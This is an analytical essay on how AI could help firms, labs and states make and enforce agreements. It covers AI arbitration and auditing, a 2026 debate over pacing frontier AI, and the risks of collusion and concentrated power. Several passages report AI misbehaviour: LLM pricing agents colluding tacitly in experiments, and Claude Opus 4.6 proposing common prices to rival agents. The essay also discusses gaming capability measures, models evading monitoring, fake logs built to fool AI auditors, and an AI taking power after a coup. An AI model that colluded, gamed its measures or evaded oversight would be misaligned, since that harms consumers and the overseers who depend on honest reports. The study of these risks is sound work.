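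A conditional commitment removes this risk. Each firm signs a contract that obliges it to slow down only if all five sign. If any firm refuses, all of them are free to race. A firm that signs gets 10 if the others also sign and 6 if they don't, while a firm that refuses gets 6, so signing cannot leave a firm worse off. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Krier expects AI agents to make such deals much easier because they can tie their actions to shared contracts, whereas people today have to guess what everyone else will do.

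This contract hardly needs enforcing, because once all five firms have signed, each does better by keeping its word. Nor does a firm gain by signing in bad faith, since a racing firm gets 6 whether or not it has fooled the others.

The agreement does have weaknesses. The firms must agree on what counts as slowing down. Because all five must sign, the last firm to do so can demand as much as 16 from the other four, which each gain 4. A sixth firm might also start racing later, which would leave the five signatories with nothing unless a clause released them, but that clause would also allow any newcomer to end the agreement.

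### When cheating pays

Now suppose that a firm gets 12 if it races while the other four slow down, because it takes most of the market. Racing is then better whatever the others do, since the firm gets 12 instead of 10 if they all slow down, and 6 instead of 0 if they don't. Trust no longer helps. Even a firm that is certain the others will slow down gains 2 by cheating, so all five might sign the conditional contract and then break it.

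The contract now needs a penalty. Let d be the chance that somebody catches a cheat, and F the penalty. Cheating yields 12 − dF on average, so honesty pays if

d × F > 2

| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty must exceed | Deposits needed from all five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

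The last column assumes the firms pay the penalty in advance as a deposit, so nobody has to collect it after a firm cheats. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, whoever holds the deposits controls more than $40 billion, which is twice what the agreement is worth. If they catch 80 percent, the deposits are less than a third as large. A group that fears creating a powerful enforcer should therefore spend heavily on inspection.

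If the firms can react quickly, they might not need a penalty, or anyone to hold a deposit or have authority over the others. Suppose the other four start racing again as soon as they catch a cheat, early enough to reduce the cheat's payoff from 12 to 6. Cheating then yields 12 − 6d, which is less than 10 whenever d is above one third.

False alarms are the main danger of this approach. If an inspection wrongly accuses an honest firm 2 percent of the time, and each of the five firms has four inspections a year, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. The agreement could collapse within a year even though every firm kept it. Preventing that requires a hearing for the accused firm before the others speed up, with a judge they all accept.

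### Judges, deposits and inspectors

Forethought has sketched how AI arbitration might work. The parties put a standard clause in their contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator. Before they commit, the system reads the contract and asks them to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, it gathers records, interviews both sides, considers the case from several viewpoints, such as legal precedent and each party's own, and explains its decision. A party that disagrees can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

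Low cost matters because people can't use a right that costs more to enforce than it is worth. If a night of forbidden lorries does $300 of harm to a household, the developer can ignore the midnight rule when an arbitrator charges $3,000, but the household will bring a case when it costs $20.

Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. But they may lack the judgement for high-stakes disputes, and they cannot yet resolve conflicting digital evidence about physical events. For example, a household might submit a recording of an engine at 1 a.m. while the developer submits a gate log showing no arrivals, and either could be fake. Forethought therefore suggests starting with disputes that take place entirely online, or running the AI alongside a human arbitrator who makes the actual decision.

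The operator of an AI adjudicator is in the best position to corrupt it. A company that handles a million disputes could slightly favour the businesses that bring it work, and no single household would see the pattern. Random audits, which are part of Forethought's design, could reveal it if the auditors don't work for the company. The households also need a say in which adjudicator the contract names, because otherwise the developer's lawyers will choose.

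Escrow is a way to ensure that the winner gets paid. The developer might deposit $50,000 with a third party before the depot opens, and software would pay the affected households $500 for each proven breach. Krier admits that enforcing a tiny contract can cost more than the contract is worth, and he proposes automated escrow and reputation systems as the solution. Holding deposits is routine today, but determining whether a lorry came is hard. If the software relies on a microphone at the gate, both sides have a reason to tamper with it, and the company holding the money might be tempted too. Reputation works well for a haulier that deals with thousands of streets, but less well for a developer that builds one depot and leaves.

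The racing firms have a different problem, because the evidence is what they most want to hide from each other. Forethought proposes confidential monitoring, in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all of one organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. In a report to both sides, it answers the questions and states how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. It then deletes the data. A rival would learn that a firm had kept within the limit, but not how the firm trains its models.

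Forethought considers AI auditing technically difficult. A cheating firm could show the auditor a fake computer system with logs written by another AI. The auditor's builder could program it to leak secrets or overlook one firm's violations. More ambitious designs would use hardware to prove which program is running and that the program cannot keep or share the data. For now, Forethought suggests simpler uses, such as showing investors that a company is viable without disclosing its detailed accounts. It also proposes building prototypes designed to distinguish real computing environments from fake ones.

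Structured transparency applies a similar idea to public bodies. An AI system reads an institution's internal records in a sealed environment and compares them with its officials' public statements. Forethought illustrates the need for this with the British Post Office's Horizon IT scandal, which involved hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Inspectors who already have legal access to records could use a simple version today, but continuous access would probably require new laws.

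Even a fairly accurate system could do damage. Suppose a council hands over a million records, 50 of which contradict its public statements. A system that finds all 50 but wrongly flags one in every thousand sound records would flag about 1,050 in total, 95 percent of them wrongly. A hostile politician who controlled the system could publish them all and make an ordinary council look corrupt. Forethought wants humans to review the most important findings and suggests giving the accused a right of reply.

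Forethought also expects businesses to pay for AI negotiation and arbitration, but doubts that they will pay enough for the two kinds of monitoring, which need large investments up front and benefit almost everyone a little. If that is right, AI will help people make agreements well before it can help them check whether others keep them. Governments might pay for the inspectors instead, and could then influence what the inspectors look for.

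### Promises by the powerful

Enforcement ultimately depends on somebody who can compel people. Krier accepts this, so his scheme keeps the courts as a backstop. He wants the state to stop planning and become a "framework guarantor", which enforces contracts, protects basic rights and forbids catastrophic risks. A state that can do all this can also take people's property, and there is no court above the state to stop it.

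Economists know this problem through the political Coase theorem, which extends Coase's reasoning from markets to politics. Under the theorem, if bargaining has no transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. The economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out that the powerful cannot credibly make the promises this requires. A ruler might promise to leave investors most of their profits, but once they have built their factories, nobody can stop the ruler from taking everything. The investors foresee this and build nothing, although both sides would have been better off with the deal.

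The problem is worse when power is shifting. Suppose two groups have $100 million to divide each year for three years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the fight costs each side $10 million. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = $140 million from fighting, while equal shares would give each $150 million. But suppose that from next year one group will be strong enough to take whatever it wants. The most it can credibly offer the other is all of this year's $100 million, because nobody could hold it to a promise about later years. The other group expects $140 million from fighting now, so it does better to fight. Both groups would prefer equal shares to a fight, but they can't secure that deal through negotiation, however skilful. Firms that expect one rival to pull far ahead have the same reason to make a binding agreement early.

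Krier replies to Acemoglu that open negotiation between AI delegates creates a public record of what everything is worth to people, which makes seizing property or taking bribes politically riskier. He would also apply AI to the government itself, to audit public spending, detect when an industry has captured its regulator, and resolve disputes automatically.

Publicity can restrain a ruler because citizens deciding whether to resist face much the same problem as the firms in their original race. A citizen who refuses to pay an unlawful tax is fairly safe if most others refuse too, but in serious trouble if they don't. People who are unsure whether others will refuse therefore pay. When the ruler publicly breaks a promise, everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, which may give them enough confidence to refuse together. Delegates could also collect commitments to refuse that take effect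 only once enough people have joined.

This protection lasts only as long as the ruler needs something that citizens can withhold. A ruler with automated factories, offices and police could break an agreement in full public view. Krier himself expects the state to be "gradually automated", which would remove some of the officials who might refuse an unlawful order. The government being audited may well also control the computers that run the auditing software.

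Laboratory evidence suggests that modest improvements in people's ability to bind themselves may not be enough. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, found that players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even if some players had more ways than others. But only large improvements had a significant effect. Players also cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could commit to little, and less when they could commit to a lot. A laboratory game is very different from a government, but the result counts against relying on publicity alone. Krier's tools look most useful in a working democracy, where they would add to the courts and elections that already restrain the government.

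Dividing the power to punish offers stronger protection. Suppose seven independent bodies each hold a key to the racing firms' deposits, and any four of them can impose a penalty. If somebody who wants to abuse that power has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each body, the chance of corrupting at least four is about 0.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single enforcer. A guilty firm with the same odds would also have to corrupt four bodies to escape its penalty. Requiring all seven to agree would make abuse even less likely, but a guilty firm could then escape by corrupting just one body, and would have a 52 percent chance of doing so.

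The calculation assumes that the seven bodies fail independently, but seven AI adjudicators running on the same model could all make the same mistake or fall for the same trick. Forethought suggests a further check it calls "charter tech", software that reads a set of rules, predicts how people will behave under them and looks for ways to abuse them. The firms could run it on their enforcement rules before signing, although anyone planning to take control of the deposits could run it too.

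### The attempt to slow down AI in 2026

For much of 2026, the leading AI companies were in a position like that of the five firms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among their leaders that progress may soon have to slow, although no lab can risk slowing down alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

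If an AI lab cannot slow down alone, the kind of agreement it needs depends on what it would gain by racing while the others slowed down. If it would gain nothing, a commitment that takes effect once every lab has signed could be enough. If it would win the market, as in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to inspect the labs and punish those that cheat. The labs' public statements fit the first case, but the profits available to a leader make the second more likely.

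On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

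They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

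Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in kind on 4 December by publishing his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Labs measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned from large amounts of text, so it misses whatever the model gains later from reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models:

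| Comparison | Pretraining score | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 was better | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a lab could easily worsen its score on purpose without weakening the model. Finally, he argues that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

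Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also worry about gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still favour perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme, and think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

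If a lab can distort the measure without giving anything up, the chance of catching a cheat is close to zero, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would be impossibly large. Kaplan wants labs to also track what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger but harder for an outsider to check. An inspector could test a raw model's perplexity on a text the lab had never seen, but she would need almost as much access as an employee to find out how much AI speeds up the lab's research.

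Anthropic has given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This access improves verification, though only at a company that volunteered for it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include evaluators with such access, audits, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

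Governments have moved more slowly. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration on 9 November. They promised outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a commitment that depended on all four joining would not have taken effect. Later that month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

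Only one of the year's proposals had an obvious penalty. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. Those that broke the rules could lose access.

| Proposal | Who verifies | Who enforces |
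|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not specified | Not specified |
| Altman's forum | The forum's experts | The forum, by withholding AI |
| Amodei's principles | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The state, if they become law |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | Independent checkers, yet to be agreed | Undecided |

Withholding AI could be an effective penalty because suppliers can just stop providing it, but it works best against countries and companies that depend on someone else's models. OpenAI and its main rivals have their own, so the forum would have little power over the labs most able to race, while the US government and a few suppliers would gain a great deal of power over everyone else. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki go further and propose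 an international organisation that could slow frontier development. That organisation would need some way to compel the labs themselves.

The labs may resist mandatory outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for such audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, an AI researcher, would rather see the labs design a pacing system voluntarily before the US government steps in. A voluntary system could work if no lab gains by racing alone. If one does, the labs would be choosing their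 own inspectors, and each would have a reason to choose a lenient one.

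## Who gains the ability to coordinate, and against whom

An economist could describe a pact among AI labs to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Conditional commitments, deposits and confidential inspectors would help the labs keep to a safety limit, but they would work just as well for cement makers who wanted to keep prices high. Forethought admits that companies could use the tools it sketches to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup.

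### Ten thousand residents and three firms

Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 10,000 residents $30 a year, or $300,000 in total, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. If joining a campaign takes $50 worth of a resident's time, hardly anyone joins and the smoke continues. With AI delegates at $1 each, the residents could organise for $10,000 and pay for the filter, for a total well below what the smoke costs them. Some would still let others pay, but conditional commitments would reduce that problem.

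Now suppose three firms sell heating fuel to the same residents. If they together raise each resident's bill by $30 a year, they collect the same $300,000, or $100,000 per firm. Their managers could already find each other without AI, but they held back because price fixing is illegal and someone might expose them.

Easier communication helps the residents more, since organising 10,000 people used to be far harder than organising three. Needing fewer people helps the firms, because it makes a secret easier to keep. If a price-fixing scheme needs 20 employees, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 64 percent. If software replaces most of those employees and only two people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The residents campaign in public, so they don't get this benefit.

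The firms can also afford better models, and in Anthropic's trading experiment the stronger model got better prices without the other side noticing. Forethought worries that automated negotiation and facilitation will use a lot of computing power, which would favour the wealthy. A firm also already has a budget, a lawyer and someone with the authority to agree, while the residents must first decide who speaks for them. AI may therefore reduce the difficulty of organising most for large groups, but still reach small, organised groups first.

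### Prices that stay high without a meeting

Cartels used to need some form of communication. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI pricing agents could collude without it. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating or reveal that the rival was an AI, and the agents could not exchange messages.

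Under the experiment's demand formula, if a unit costs $1 to make, two competing firms would each charge about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. At the higher price the firms would sell 73 units instead of 94, but their profits would be about 50 percent larger.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the firms then earned close to what a monopolist would. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, which led to lower prices. The agents' plans mentioned price wars in only 239 of 88,419 sentences, but more than 90% of those sentences favoured avoiding one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence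 about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Weaker models can collude too. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tacit collusion (collusion without an explicit agreement) between agents running on an open model with only 7 billion parameters, even though the agents started out believing that prices should be near the competitive level. Restricting access to the strongest models would therefore not prevent such collusion.

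Keeping prices high is harder in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first had seven older learning algorithms compete in pairs in such a market. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended up near the competitive price. The results for language models depended on their setup. Agents that chose a price every round, after reading the unsummarised record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, drifted towards the competitive level when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost.

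An inspector could therefore approve the model and its instructions and still miss the collusion. Certification would have to test the whole set-up, including what the agent sees and how often it acts.

The number of sellers matters as well. In the simplest textbook model, n sellers share the monopoly profit equally. A seller who undercuts the others takes the entire profit once and gets nothing afterwards. If a seller values next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's, keeping the price high pays when

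δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports what happened when researchers varied the number of AI sellers, with ten runs for each:

| Sellers | Smallest δ that supports a high price in the textbook model | Average number of rounds before lasting collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 195 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 208 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 542 |
| 5 | 0.80 | None within 1,000 rounds |

Five sellers probably failed to collude because they had trouble settling on a price without talking, not because they were impatient. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a firm whose rivals respond within a month has a discount factor (δ) of about 0.992, which in the textbook model is enough to sustain collusion among more than a hundred sellers. If so, letting agents talk could remove much of the protection that buyers get from having many sellers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*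 (2026) reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending business, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

These are all simulations, and real markets have more products, more sellers and customers who may use agents of their own. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but that is only a correlation. They also report that airlines including Delta have begun using generative AI in pricing. If such agents keep prices high, prosecutors may struggle to find an agreement or intention behind those prices. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has warned companies that saying "the model did it" is not compliance.

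### Rulers who no longer need people

A cartel takes money from its customers. AI might also help small groups take control of a state, because it weakens an old check on power. Rulers and owners have always needed workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to coups. According to a summary in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), it describes three dangers: AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they might have loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Each would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. The summary suggests requiring AI to obey the law, buying military AI from several providers, and giving several branches of government oversight. An AI that reliably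 refused unlawful orders could be a stronger check than a conscript who might obey out of fear, provided the leader could not retrain the AI.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a coup leader would have to trust the AI. With few people left to supervise it, an AI with goals of its own could more easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful leader, but an overconfident one might go ahead, and everyone else would then face the dangers of both a coup and an AI takeover.

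A government can also neglect its people without breaking any laws. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, argues that states and companies invest in people mainly because people produce taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power. Countries that depend on oil or minerals have less reason to pay for schools, and many treat their citizens badly. If AI does most of the work, governments everywhere could have similar incentives. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments to become much more dependent on taxing AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue.

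One argument for good institutions contrasts Norway, whose democratic institutions turned oil into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is rich in minerals but very poor. A reader objected that these countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions were the cause. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job without becoming dangerous in itself.

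A better comparison from the essays is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Resource wealth therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine cite political scientists who think Oman's rulers built a welfare state partly because they feared a revolt. If they are right, the citizens' ability to act together mattered a great deal. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to weaken that ability.

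*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for over a century. If AI takes over the work, people will have less to spend, so companies will have less reason to make what people want. Governments will depend less on people's taxes, and automating police and offices will leave fewer people who could refuse an order. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

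Kulveit and colleagues think people may fail to notice and stop it, because losses in one area weaken their defences in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which allows more automation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People organise, panic, strike and pass laws, sometimes well before a technology arrives, and such conflicts could slow AI down or change its direction.

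Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a fuller account of opposition. But opponents have to organise, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. The tools that could help 10,000 residents act together would therefore be most useful while others still depend on the residents' work, taxes or votes.

### Could AIs merge?

If AI systems can coordinate with each other much more easily than people can, they may form larger units than any company or state today. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept missed deals when each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to supervise managers and staff whose interests differ from the company's. Two AIs could perhaps avoid both sets of problems by creating a third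 AI that pursued the goals of both.

In the simplest version, the new AI would maximise a weighted average of the old AIs' goals:

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the original AIs, and w is the weight on U₁. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a separate buyer and seller lose 16 percent of the possible gains from trade even under the best procedure. After a merger they would lose nothing, because neither part could gain by lying to the other. But they would still have to agree on w, and each could try to get a larger weight by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

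Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws to keep peace with each other as with people. The robots would then have a reason to preserve the laws that protected human property. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. A second concern was that an AI that its owner can switch off may be unable to merge with one that nobody can switch off, which could put safer designs at a disadvantage.

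*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) disputes the assumption that they will. AIs may not have explicit goals that anyone could average, in which case "merging" is no easier for them than for people. They might inspect each other's code, but with today's understanding of neural networks, that would be like two people trying to build trust by exchanging brain scans.

A different version of the argument does not need explicit goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) imagines copies of one AI, which could all serve one person, running much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Big companies waste a lot of effort on office politics and checking that employees are working, whereas copies with the same values could tell each other the truth.

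The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found this convincing for AI that reliably does what its owner intends, but raised several objections in the comments below the post. He argued that explaining a huge plan to everyone who has to carry it out takes a lot of effort, even if they all want it to succeed, and that competition law already stops monopolies from merging. He thought the greater danger was a government using AI this way after its citizens had lost control over it.

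Dai replied that a giant company could keep its divisions separate and have them charge each other efficient prices. Countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies waste resources, so a more efficient AI-run monopoly would weaken that reason. A country that allowed one might outgrow its rivals. Shah answered that less efficient countries don't simply disappear, and that voters may continue to want limits on concentrated power. Dai accepted that voters' fears would still count but expected countries that kept such limits to lose influence. (Dai also pointed out that many Western thinkers once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and called this a "cautionary tale" about predicting the future from theory.)

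The version with copies is more plausible than the one with merged goals, because one operator can already run many copies of a model. But copies do not automatically share a goal. If two households' delegates run on the same model, each still has instructions to serve its own household. Even a perfectly united AI would have to learn from households how much the depot harmed them, so honesty among its parts would not solve the problem of private information among people.

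### The danger of too little coordination

A society that discouraged new ways to coordinate in order to avoid these dangers would remain exposed to the opposite one, in which competition pushes everyone towards an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose that having a person approve important decisions adds 5 percent to costs in an industry with profit margins of 3 percent. A firm that keeps human approval after its rivals have dropped it will lose money. Human approval would then disappear even if every owner and customer preferred that all firms keep it.

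Gradual disempowerment is partly a coordination failure. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms and governments that resist handing decisions to AI will lose out to those that don't. Firms that use AI have a further advantage because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, with few equivalents for AI. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind one that did not. If Dai is right about economies of scale, it could even be hard for one country to keep rules against concentrated power. Assadi's evolutionary future describes the same danger over the long run.

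The countries developing AI have a similar problem. Forethought thinks that most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would want to slow down an explosion in AI capabilities, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their own positions. Each country might fear that the other would speed up in secret. But the two would face this choice repeatedly and could probably spy on each other well enough to detect a violation, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

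The speed of detection is crucial. Suppose two countries face the same payoffs as the five racing firms, but every month: 10 each while both hold back, 12 for one that secretly races, and 6 each once the other finds out and races too. The cheat gains 2 a month until it is caught and loses 4 a month afterwards. If detection takes k months, and a country values each month at a fraction δ of the month before, honesty pays when

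δᵏ > 1/3

With δ = 0.9, the agreement survives as long as detection takes no more than ten months. If AI is advancing so fast that a short lead might be decisive, the countries will care less about later months, which lowers δ. With δ = 0.7, they have only three months to detect a violation. A cartel member considering undercutting the others faces much the same calculation, so faster monitoring can help a cement cartel keep prices high as well as support an arms-control treaty.

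The remedies can also concentrate power. A single international project, or one country with a large lead, could slow down more easily because it would face less competition. Forethought warns that this could produce one extremely powerful organisation. It prefers versions that spread control, such as a country with several AI companies and strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a project that includes the whole world.

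Forethought also recommends expiry dates as a safeguard. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with an interim agreement. They began negotiating a permanent one after five years, and it took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date would be less useful if an organisation had become too powerful to dismantle by the time its mandate ran out.

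### Which tools to build first

Forethought proposes addressing both dangers by developing what it calls "defence-favoured" coordination tools. It argues that companies will build coordination technology anyway because it is so useful, but that people who worry about misuse can still influence which versions appear first and who can use them. It recommends that they favour tools that help large, open groups protect themselves over tools that mainly help small groups act in secret.

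Forethought considers open facilitation fairly safe, since a group that deliberates in public has little chance to conspire. It considers software for finding flaws in an organisation's rules fairly safe too, as long as everyone can use it. A matchmaking service that introduces people with similar aims is harder to design safely, because governments and companies can spy on its users if it reveals too much about them, while criminals can use it to find each other if it reveals too little.

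The market alone may not favour large groups, because whole societies are slow to adopt new tools and no particular person or organisation captures the benefits of better public debate. Forethought therefore wants people to start early on tools for very large groups and for diplomacy.

Choosing the right tools will be difficult, because openness doesn't reliably distinguish good coordination from bad. The pricing agents in the experiments coordinated through prices that both sides could see, so publishing more information about prices might help a cartel. Workers who want to form a union may need to hide their plans from their employer, and inspectors at rival AI labs must keep the labs' secrets to do their work. It also matters whom an agreement burdens and whether those people can object. The AI labs could publish the terms of a safety limit and invite the public to challenge them, but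 the three fuel firms could hardly do the same with a plan to raise prices.

Forethought says it is not yet confident which tools are best to build and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. Researchers could start with a simulation that gives the same tool to the 10,000 residents and the three fuel firms. They could then measure which side gained more, how much that depended on secrecy, and whether the result changed when the firms got the tool a year earlier.

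## Institutional designs compared

The same coordination tool can leave people with more or less control, depending on the institution that uses it. If two towns use identical AI mediators, residents have more control in the town where they vote on the mediator's proposal than in the one where a planning officer simply files it.

Most proposals for AI-enabled coordination resemble one of five designs. An AI-assisted central planner gathers the information and decides. In a market of AI delegates, each household's delegate bargains with the developer's. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot study a question together. The version compared here adds an AI mediator, and everybody votes afterward. Delegated voting lets people lend their votes to each other. In the last design, small local bodies decide what they can, larger bodies decide matters that affect more than one locality, and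 the same law applies to all of them.

| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who can refuse | Who holds the information | Who enforces | How errors are corrected | How control could concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted central planner | The planning authority | The authority and the developer | The authority and its AI's operator | The authority | Appeals, courts, elections | Officers approve whatever the AI drafts |
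| Market of AI delegates | Anyone who makes an offer | Every household | Households and their delegates | Courts and deposits | Users correct their delegates | One company or model runs most delegates |
| Assembly with an AI mediator, then a vote | The council and the mediator's operator | A majority of voters | Members and the mediator | The council | New drafts before the vote, or a later vote | The operator chooses which drafts people see |
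| Delegated voting | Whoever may submit proposals | A majority of votes, including lent ones | Mostly the delegates | The body that holds the vote | Voters take back their votes | A few delegates hold a majority |
| Nested local bodies under a shared law | Each body, on its own matters | The body most affected, within legal limits | Residents, who pass on what others need | Local monitors first, then courts | Local rule changes, appeals, copying other places | A local clique or the level above takes over |

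### One offer to a hundred households

Suppose the developer offers all 100 households a flat $5,500. This would cost $550,000 and leave the developer $50,000. The 80 least affected households would gain $3,500 each, 15 would lose $4,500 each, and the 5 by the gate would lose $34,500 each. The gains exceed the losses by the full $90,000.

A planner could approve this offer in an afternoon, or order something fairer. For the same $550,000, the developer could pay every household its harm plus $400, leaving all 100 better off. But the planner would have to know or guess the harms. It needs only a rough total to recognise that the depot is worth having, since it would reject the depot by mistake only if it overestimated the harm by more than about 18 percent. Paying the right people requires a good estimate for each household, which is much harder to get. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026)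 also argue in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for choosing which goal a planner should optimise, and that a system that runs on data can neglect things people care about but cannot easily measure, such as trust and friendship.

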